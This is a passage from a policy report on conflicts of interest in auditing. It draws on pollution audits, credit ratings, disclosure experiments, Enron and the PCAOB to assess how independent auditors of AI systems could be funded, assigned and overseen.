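Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, and the incentive model supports this. Higher pay alone would let auditors keep the extra money or pass some back to the plant. With only random assignment, a plant could still bribe its auditor, and an auditor on a low fixed fee would still have a reason to skip measurements. Re-checks alone would leave plants free to hire the firm with the most lenient reputation. In the model, random assignment reduces *p*, re-checks raise *q*, and good pay raises *L* because an auditor loses more if the regulator strikes it off. A government that copied only the central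 fund would have no good reason to expect the same results as Gujarat.

### Who pays for credit ratings

The effect of who pays is easier to isolate in credit ratings, because one large rating agency changed who paid it several years before a rival did. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

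Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. That increase was enough to reduce the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. This pattern fits a conflict of interest better than a decision by S&P to follow Moody's more closely. The increase was too small for anyone to prove that a particular rating was wrong. AI auditors have similar room for judgment when they classify a chatbot's borderline answers.

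Having someone other than the audited company pay doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings were biased towards the interests of the investor paying for them. An investor who already owns a company's bonds, for instance, would like a high rating. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably scrutinize the rating. If hospitals paid for audits of a medical chatbot, a hospital that had already built a service around it might also prefer a reassuring report.

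Greater competition may not help either. Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating market for decades, and regulators wanted more competition. When a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded and predicted default less accurately (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). One plausible reason is that a client with more agencies to choose from can more easily leave a strict one, which increases *p*.

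This finding is open to challenge because Fitch may have gained customers in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question and corrected for this kind of problem. Evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* looked at ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators reduced the temptation to win customers with generous ratings. More AI auditors would add useful expertise and capacity, but increasing their number does not by itself protect against leniency while developers choose among them.

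### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure leaves the payment in place and relies on readers to correct for its influence. This works only if readers correct by the right amount and disclosure doesn't make the auditor more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that both conditions can fail.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some students guessed the value of jars of coins, which they saw from about three feet away for ten seconds, and earned more for accurate guesses. The rest were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read. In one group, advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate. In the other two, advisers earned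 more when the guesses were too high, and the guessers knew this in only one of those two groups.

| How advisers earned more | Average suggestion | Amount above adviser's own estimate | Guessers' average error | Guessers' average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
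| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more than twice as much as those whose conflict was hidden. Guessers who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the suggestions had risen by $4, so their guesses were less accurate. They also earned less, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

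Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects readers to discount a figure may raise it to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less obliged to show restraint because the reader has been warned. They call this moral licensing, and it can affect people who would never knowingly cheat a client.

The coin experiment was flawed because people generally underestimated the value of the jars, which held $18.16 on average. As a result, advisers who exaggerated a little were sometimes closer to the truth than honest ones. Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four local houses. The participants had much better information, and each guesser kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand so that nobody would miss it.

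The results were similar. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices about $31,400 above their own estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict about $51,600 above. Disclosure reduced guessers' earnings by more than a third, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, and this time the difference was statistically significant. In the last two rounds, telling participants the true price of the previous house didn't noticeably help, although two rounds may be too few to learn from.

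People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In a separate experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions and suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

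Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*) tested strategic exaggeration and moral licensing in further experiments and again found that disclosure could backfire. These experiments support the earlier finding, but the same three researchers ran them, so results from other teams deserve particular attention.

### Experiments that favor disclosure

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three other experiments in which disclosure helped. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found that it helped when the people receiving advice could punish bad advice. Sah found that it reduced bias in medical settings, where it may remind professionals of the rule that patients come first.

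Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range for the right answer, so an adviser who reported something outside it was plainly lying, and the next round of feedback exposed the lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, bad advisers could not escape punishment once an investor chose to impose it, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. In some of Sah's tests, medical advisers knew for certain that they were recommending the worse option, while financial advisers could plausibly claim to have made an honest mistake. That makes it hard to tell whether medical ethics or the lack of an excuse explains the difference between the two groups.

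These are good objections, though Cain has an obvious interest in defending his own earlier experiments. The two sets of results are also fairly consistent with each other. Disclosure seems to work when outsiders can identify bad advice and penalize the adviser for it, and to fail when the adviser can always say that the matter was uncertain. In the incentive model, disclosure is most useful when *q* and *L* are already substantial, so it works better alongside re-checks than in place of them.

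A doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company may sincerely believe that its drug is best for the patient, so even an honest professional may need checking. Cain and Banker argue that conflicts of interest mostly work by influencing what people believe in uncertain cases. An AI evaluator faces the same kind of uncertainty when deciding whether a model's strange behavior is a serious warning or a harmless quirk. If the evaluator discloses that the developer paid for the evaluation, readers still can't tell whether the payment affected that decision, and the evaluator may not know either.

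Patients' reactions to such ties are inconsistent. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites surveys in which patients who believed that doctors accept gifts from drug companies trusted doctors significantly less. The surveys also found that patients consider the gifts more influential than doctors do. But Cain cites research suggesting that few people can imagine a conflict of interest affecting their own doctor. AI customers may similarly be suspicious of company-paid auditors in general but still trust the one that approved a product they already use.

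Experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when they could decline in private. This should be a minor problem for published audits, since an insurer can ignore a report without offending its author. It could matter more inside a company where managers have to question an auditor they meet every week.

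Many readers of AI audits are also more experienced than the students in Cain's experiments. They are regulators, insurers or large customers who read several reports a year, and Cain expected disclosure to help such readers. But they have no obvious way to adjust a "pass", whereas a reader who distrusts a price estimate can subtract a few dollars from it. To allow for a conflict of interest, they would need the underlying scores, the size of the fee, the share of the auditor's income it represents and the company's rights to end the contract. They could then roughly estimate *p* and *V*, which they can't do from a sentence saying that the auditor "received funding". They also need the information early enough to use it, and the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not get it in time.

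### Pooled funds and assigned auditors for AI

Several proposals would stop AI developers from paying their auditors directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

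An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set conditions for assessors, rotate them between companies after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865.

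Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at their second level of assurance costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest of these contributions could pay for several. But a levy on capital spending alone would favor developers that rent their computers from a cloud company, because they have little capital spending of their own. A levy on total computing costs would be fairer.

A voluntary fund also depends on its contributors' goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but the Forum's members are the companies that the assessors would examine. A company that disliked a report could reduce its next contribution or press for stricter entry conditions that excluded the assessor. A compulsory levy would stop companies from cutting their contributions, and publishing the reasons for every exclusion would make it harder to shut out an assessor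 over an unwelcome report.

In the incentive model, a single fund can create a stronger conflict of interest than it removes, unless its managers have little discretion over who gets the next job. Suppose the managers listen to complaints from developers, so that a critical report raises an auditor's chance of losing future work by 10 percentage points. If that work is worth $3 million, honesty costs the auditor an expected $300,000, which is less than the $500,000 expected cost of misleading in the earlier example. But if the fund pays for all frontier audits and the auditor's future work from it is worth $10 million, honesty costs an expected $1 million and misleading is again more profitable. Drawing auditors at random from a list would help, because a complaint couldn't affect the draw, but developers might then try to influence the list.

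Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including regulators, insurers and business customers in high-risk industries. They think payment by regulators or insurers deserves particular attention. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want an accurate report. But they found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and recommend none of them in particular. A regulator-run pool would also expose auditors to political pressure, especially if the government were a major customer of the company under audit.

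None of these funds would give auditors access to models, which METR mainly depends on developers to provide. If a developer can still refuse an assigned auditor or limit what it sees, an auditor that writes a critical report still risks losing access. Assigned auditors would need a right of access, and the fund would have to publish any refusal by a developer.

### From hundreds of factories to a few AI developers

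Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier models. Many of their employers specialize, so a fund couldn't sensibly send a group that studies deceptive models to test whether a chatbot helps people make pathogens. If three organizations could do the biological test, but one had advised the developer and another's lead expert owned shares in the developer, only one would be eligible for random selection.

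Frequent reassignment would also waste expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. An auditor of AI systems might therefore stay with a client for two or three years despite the familiarity threat, while a second organization repeats some of its tests.

Re-checking a random sample of audits would also work less well for AI evaluators that do few audits. In Gujarat, an audit team could cover 15 plants a year. If each audit has a 20% chance of being re-checked, the team has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8^15) of at least one re-check a year. At the same rate, an evaluator that audited two AI developers a year would have only a 36% chance. With so few audits, it would make more sense to re-check part of every one.

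Some AI tests are easier to repeat than a pollution reading, which changes from day to day. If the developer keeps an exact copy of the model, a second evaluator can ask it the same questions with the same settings and expect a similar score. But nobody can re-check a broad judgment this way. For example, another competent team might have estimated Anthropic's acceleration differently than METR did. Paying a bonus for agreement in such cases would be a mistake, because it would reward evaluators for guessing what their colleagues will conclude.

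Credit rating is a closer match in this respect, since raters also judge uncertain future events. Its history suggests that an AI auditor chosen by its client is more likely to tilt a borderline verdict in the client's favor than to invent data. The largest contracts may also need the closest scrutiny, because S&P's ratings rose where more money was at stake. However, researchers can eventually check credit ratings against actual defaults, while an AI audit that wrongly dismisses a small chance of catastrophe could look correct for years.

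Accurate reports may also have less effect on AI developers than on Gujarat's plants. The plants' regulator could cut off their electricity, yet only the worst polluters reduced their pollution. The White House accord is voluntary, so a developer with a bad report might face embarrassment, lost customers or a fall in its share price, but not necessarily a penalty.

A trial in AI would settle more of these questions than further comparison with factories and bonds. Six or so developers are too few to split into two groups, but each releases several models a year, and each model goes through many tests. A fund could randomly assign each test to either the developer's preferred evaluator or one the developer did not choose. A third organization could then repeat a sample of both sets of tests without knowing who ran them first. If the preferred evaluators consistently reported safer results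 than the repeat tests showed, and the assigned evaluators did not, developers would find it hard to defend their right to choose evaluators.

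## How auditors are approved: company accounts after Enron and AI auditors today

A fund that assigns auditors at random needs someone to decide which auditors are eligible. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States gave much of the job of approving financial auditors to a dedicated regulator. AI auditors have no equivalent regulator, and in most places anyone may sell AI audits. Most of the available credentials are voluntary.

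### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron hid debts and inflated its profits through partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved those accounts year after year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, a case of self-review, and several of Enron's finance staff had previously worked for Andersen.

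Enron paid Andersen about $1 million a week in fees. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion, so Enron supplied well under 1% of it, and a rule capping one client's share at 10% or 15% would not have stopped the arrangement. The Houston office depended on Enron more than the firm as a whole did, and the partner who ran the Enron audit depended on it most. In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. One of Andersen's in-house specialists had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and a month after the meeting, following a complaint from Enron, Andersen took the specialist off Enron work.

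Andersen had the approvals that existed at the time. Its accountants held state licenses, and the big firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen gave up auditing listed companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

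### What the Sarbanes–Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. One of its aims, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), was to deal with auditors who had become too close to the companies that hired them. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, supervises the board.

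| Control | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Registration | A firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a company listed in the US |
| Standards | The PCAOB sets auditing standards, subject to SEC approval |
| Inspections | Every year for firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years for other firms that audit them |
| Sanctions | The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing and revoke a firm's registration |
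| Consulting | An auditor may not sell an audit client services such as bookkeeping, internal auditing, valuations or the design of financial systems |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the audit after five years |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company if one of its top finance executives, or its chief executive, worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year |
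| Choice of auditor | Independent directors on the company's audit committee hire, pay and oversee the auditor |

Under Sarbanes–Oxley, the company still pays the auditor, but its managers no longer choose who checks them. The White House accord on AI doesn't specify who inside the company should hire the auditor. Sarbanes–Oxley also requires audit partners to rotate, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires whole firms to rotate. Rotating partners weakens personal ties and preserves the firm's knowledge of the client, but the firm still has an interest in keeping the fees.

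### Whether inspections improved audits

PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and interview the staff. A Part I.A finding, the most serious kind, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct.

The accounting scholar Daniel Aobdia spent two years at the PCAOB studying its inspection data for 2003 to 2013, some of it confidential. Kellogg Insight reports that after inspectors criticized an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the following year than on clients whose audits had not been inspected. Partners' hours rose by 20%. Hours also rose on other audits by the same office or partner. Two years later, fewer of the clients whose audits had been criticized had to correct their published accounts. The increase in partners' hours suggests that theeventual fixes involved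 more than paperwork, although audit firms had complained that many findings concerned paperwork or differences of judgment.

By contrast, when an audit passed inspection, its quality fell the next year and the hours spent on it fell the year after that, probably because the firm expected inspectors to look elsewhere and saw that it could do less. Of the inspected audits, 72% passed. Firms that specialized in the client's industry didn't relax in this way. Aobdia still thinks the overall effect of inspections was positive, because each of the largest firms had only about 50 of its roughly 1,000 audits inspected a year, and he suggests more random inspections to keep firms from relaxing.

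Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied auditors' opinions on the controls that companies use to prevent accounting errors. After inspectors found more faults with an audit firm's work on these controls, the firm gave more negative opinions. It gave more of them to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, which suggests that it was detecting problems better and not just being more cautious. It also charged higher fees.

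These studies are the best evidence that an overseer of AI auditors could do some good. But they concern inspectors who open individual audits and check the evidence, so they don't show that registration alone improves anything.

### The latest inspection results

The PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding:

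| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Results were worse across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, with serious deficiencies in 39% of audits in 2024, down from 46% the year before. In 2025 it found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). None of these figures represents audits in general, because inspectors choose most cases for their risk.

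EY attributes its improvement to $1 billion of investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the improvement. It puts the odds of EY's latest drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000, and calculates that the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14% or 17%, instead of 8%, if their earlier trend had continued. These figures make luck an unlikely explanation, but they can't distinguish better auditing from more lenient inspectors or a less risky selection of audits.

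The dates on the reports are also odd. The PCAOB dated all four of the previous year's reports on the same day, but this time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the board may then remove findings. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that this happened but says it is speculating. The law keeps drafts and challenges confidential, so the public can't compare what the inspectors found with what the board published. METR avoided this problem by releasing its original review of Anthropic's risk argument alongside the updated one.

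### The regulator's position in 2026

The PCAOB has turned out to be open to political influence, although Kellogg Insight's 2018 article contrasted it, as an independent non-profit, with government regulators that are open to such influence. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a provision to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed it from the final bill. Former board members had opposed the plan and reminded Congress of Enron, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former board members speak out against legislative effort to eliminate PCAOB*. The SEC then replaced every board member but one. It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive.

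The PCAOB's penalties in auditing cases fell by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, though JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* notes that this was still above the average for the previous five years. *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends accountants, describes several changes in the industry's favor. For example, PCAOB staff will now recommend naming the audited company in a settlement only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has already admitted to problems.

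Court rulings are a separate threat to the PCAOB. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected its board members too strongly from dismissal, but left the PCAOB in existence. In *Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people whom the SEC accuses of securities fraud have a right to a jury if the agency seeks fines. This matters to the PCAOB because it disciplines auditors in its own hearings and has no authority to bring such cases in federal court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog's Future at Risk After Supreme Court's SEC Ruling* (2024).

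Two accountants are now using that argument and others to try to stop disciplinary cases against them. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that they face fines of more than $1 million each and expulsion from the profession without a jury trial. The PCAOB's *Defendants Memorandum in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) says their objections to how its hearing officers are appointed have no merit. In June 2026, an appeal court decided only that one accountant could not sue anonymously, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The PCAOB keeps its disciplinary powers for now, but it is unclear for how long.

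The PCAOB also plans to change what it inspects. In its *Supplemental Request for Comment*, it says it hopes to start piloting inspections in 2027 that focus on firms' quality-control systems, and to roll them out fully in 2028. These inspections could hold a firm's leaders responsible for more than a few bad audits, and Aobdia found the biggest improvements where inspectors had also criticized the firm as a whole. But if inspectors looked mainly at systems instead of individual audits, they could approve good procedures and miss bad work, which is also a risk in the EU's platform audits.

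### Certificates, accreditation and state approval

In AI, "qualified auditor" can refer to three different kinds of approval.

| | Individual certificate | Accreditation of a firm | State approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A professional association or training company | Usually a national accreditation body | A government authority |
| What the body tests | A person's knowledge, usually by exam | The firm's competence, impartiality and procedures | Whether the firm meets conditions set by law |
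| Who can withdraw it | The association or company | The accreditation body | The authority |
| Effect of losing it | The person can usually still audit | The firm can't issue accredited certificates | The firm can't do the audits that the law reserves for approved bodies |

Certificates are the easiest form of approval to get. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) mentions one from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and another from the International Algorithmic Auditors Association. In 2025 ISACA, an association for IT auditors, added a credential called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold an auditing qualification. An exam can show that an auditor knows how bias tests work, but not that she will report a bad result to a client who might not hire her again.

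Faveri and colleagues expect organizations that sell certificates to compete on price and speed, which could lower the standard. They want governments to set a minimum for training. That would help buyers who can't tell which courses are rigorous, but auditors also need a definition of failure, which a training requirement can't provide. Faveri and colleagues ask whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%.

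ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks whether the certifying firm has competent staff and sound procedures, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. Under the general rules for such firms, a certifier may not sell consulting on management systems, and it must wait two years after doing a client's internal audits before certifying that client. The Digital Services Act requires a gap of one year after an auditor provides related services.

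An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI risks. The certifier checks whether the company assigns responsibility for those risks, assesses them and corrects failures. The provider of the medical chatbot in the first section could hold a valid certificate while the chatbot gave dangerous answers to 15% of crisis questions. A hospital could easily mistake the certificate for proof that the chatbot is safe, and the provider has little reason to correct that mistake.

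State approval has the most force, because an auditor who loses it loses the right to do the work. The EU's notified bodies are the main example in AI so far. The next section covers some US bills and state laws that would license or approve private verifiers.

### The UK's plans for a profession

The British government wants to start with individual auditors rather than firms. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, from September 2025, proposed a group of professional bodies and other organizations to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a framework of the skills that AI auditors need. These could later become the basis for professional certification or registration. The government thought accrediting firms would be harder at this stage, because the technical standards accreditation bodies would apply were still immature. It also announced £11 million for developing new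 assurance methods.

The gradual approach avoids writing poor methods into laws that are hard to change. But a voluntary code does not bind auditors who have not signed it, and a company that wants a lenient audit can hire one of them.

*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, goes into more detail on discipline. It recommends regular tests of competence, public registers of members, a complaints process, protection for whistleblowers and published disciplinary decisions, with removal from the register as the last resort. It also suggests that professional bodies consider requiring members to share client information with them. Without that access, an overseer would know only what the auditor chose to publish. METR, for example, could have shown an overseer the redacted evidence on Anthropic's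 progress only if its contract with Anthropic allowed it. The audit contract therefore has to permit this sharing, as well as the membership agreement requiring it.

### The EU AI Act's notified bodies

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in certain regulated products, and AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for data, accuracy and human oversight.

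The EU AI Act requires an outside organization, called a notified body, to check whether some high-risk AI systems meet its requirements. A national authority assesses, approves and monitors the notified body, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval. Under Article 31, the body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consulting that conflicts with their independence. New York City also restricts where auditors may work and what financial interests they may hold, but its ban on having built, sold or used the technology covers only the tool being audited.

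The provider may still choose any suitable notified body and pays for the assessment. But under the Act it must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they refuse or withdraw. A provider that fails can apply to another body, but that body will know about the refusal.

The Act lets many providers avoid notified bodies altogether:

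| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, if the provider fully applies official EU standards | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems without such standards, or where the provider doesn't fully apply them | A notified body, or a public authority for some police and immigration uses |
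| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Normally a notified body, under the rules for that product |

The provider of a hiring tool in the EU therefore assesses its own product against broad requirements, while an employer using the same tool in New York City may need an independent auditor to calculate a few ratios. The EU assessment covers much more of the system, but New York's examiner is more independent. A notified body would probably assess a medical chatbot that counts as a medical device, but it might not assess a general chatbot that people ask about chest pain.

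The practical argument for self-assessment is that few notified bodies have AI expertise, so requiring one to assess every hiring tool could keep products off the market for reasons unrelated to safety. A provider that certifies itself also remains legally responsible and can be fined. But New York's experience suggests that self-assessment works only if regulators look for violations.

In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives authorities time to approve more notified bodies.

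### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which notified bodies don't assess. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and Meta has refused.

Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test the models that pose the most serious risks. To qualify, an evaluator must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and information security good enough for the access it gets, and must commit to protecting commercial secrets. These conditions cover competence and discretion. No authority keeps a list of evaluators who meet them, so the developer is the first to judge whether an evaluator qualifies.

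A developer may skip the outside evaluation if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of such a search. A developer that finds nobody qualified must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

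That exception is sensible when an expert in a rare biological risk can't be found. But a developer could abuse it by offering a low fee, a short deadline and heavy redactions, then reporting that no qualified evaluator had accepted. A public register would make this harder, because the EU's AI Office could ask the evaluators on it what terms the developer had offered. The Code also leaves the final decision with the developer, which would have to judge how much an evaluation it failed to arrange might have changed that decision.

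### Too few auditors to be strict

Approval can exclude people who don't know how to run a test, give honest auditors some protection from cheaper and worse competitors, and allow someone to remove an auditor who misleads the public. But a regulator will hesitate to remove an auditor that nobody can replace. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Andersen's collapse reduced five firms to four, and losing another would leave many large companies with almost no choice, particularly if the remaining firms already sold them consulting.

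Auditors are even scarcer for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred full-time independent evaluators. In the wider field of AI assurance, a 2024 British government survey counted 524 companies selling it in the UK, with about 12,500 people working on it, but only 84 of the companies specialized in it. The total includes consultants and software suppliers, few of whom could test whether a model hides its abilities, so a register that counted them all as "AI auditors" would hide the shortage.

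Strict entry rules also favor large firms. Gibson Dunn reports that commenters told the PCAOB some firms had given up their registration because they had to design a full quality-control system even if they had no audits to use it on. The PCAOB has since dropped that requirement. If approval cost an AI evaluator $500,000 a year, it would take a tenth of the income of a specialist earning $5 million but a negligible share of a global accounting firm's. The accounting firms might then dominate the register, as they already dominate the EU's platform audits. However, protecting smaller firms doesn't guarantee audit quality, since BDO and Grant Thornton had deficiency rates about four times those of the Big Four.

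A register can mislead by listing firms that do no relevant audits. caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 firms registered with the PCAOB, or 60%, do none of the audits it oversees. Some had stopped paying their fees. Under a PCAOB rule, the board can treat a firm as withdrawn after two years without reports or fees. CFO Dive reports that Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, said when the agency approved the rule that inactive firms should not be able to present themselves to the public as registered. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the PCAOB moved to revoke the registration of 97 firms, the largest such group in its history. A register of AI auditors could reduce this problem by listing what each firm audited in the past year.

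The people best able to test frontier models have often learned to do it at a frontier developer. They may still own its shares, have friends there or hope to go back. Sarbanes–Oxley's one-year rule covers movement from the auditor to the client, and the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues propose would also cover movement from the client to the auditor. Such a rule should bar former lab staff only from audits of their former employer, since a wider ban would leave too few experts. A former OpenAI researcher could then audit Google, provided she had sold her OpenAI shares. If she still held them, a harsh report on Google might make her richer, so the EU's requirement that auditors be independent of competitors is useful here.

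An overseer could also approve auditors for specific kinds of work. It might approve one group to test for biological risks, another to test for bias in hiring and a third to assess a company's security. Each group would need to prove competence in only one area, so small specialists could qualify sooner, and readers would know what the approval covered.

### An overseer for AI auditors

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing to propose that governments require AI audits and that professional auditors perform them under set standards and government oversight. They argue that such oversight could start a virtuous circle in which people come to value audits, more laws require them and AI improves as a result.

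One of their examples shows why the overseer would need clear independence rules. An insurer's AI system overcharges people in certain districts, and an auditor traces this to outdated accident data. The auditor then plans the remedy, adds controls to the insurer's systems and checks compliance in later audits. The customers get fairer prices, but the auditor ends up reviewing controls it designed, which US rules on financial auditors are meant to prevent. It would be better for the auditor to report the outdated data, the insurer or a consultant to fix it, and the auditor to return to test the result.

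The PCAOB's inspections are a more useful model for an AI overseer than its registration of auditors. The overseer's staff would review a sample of audits, repeat some of the tests and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's conclusion. They should choose some of the audits at random, because firms relaxed after passing inspections. Deficiency rates like those the PCAOB reports would mean little at first, when so few audits would be inspected that one bad audit out of five would give a rate of 20%. The overseer would do better to publish what was wrong with the audit.

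An AI overseer would be harder to fund than the PCAOB. More than 8,400 public companies pay for the PCAOB, according to a former board member cited by Gibson Dunn, so no single company has much influence over its budget. If six frontier developers shared the cost of an AI overseer equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget. A compulsory levy with amounts fixed by law would help, as would also charging the many companies that build products on frontier models.

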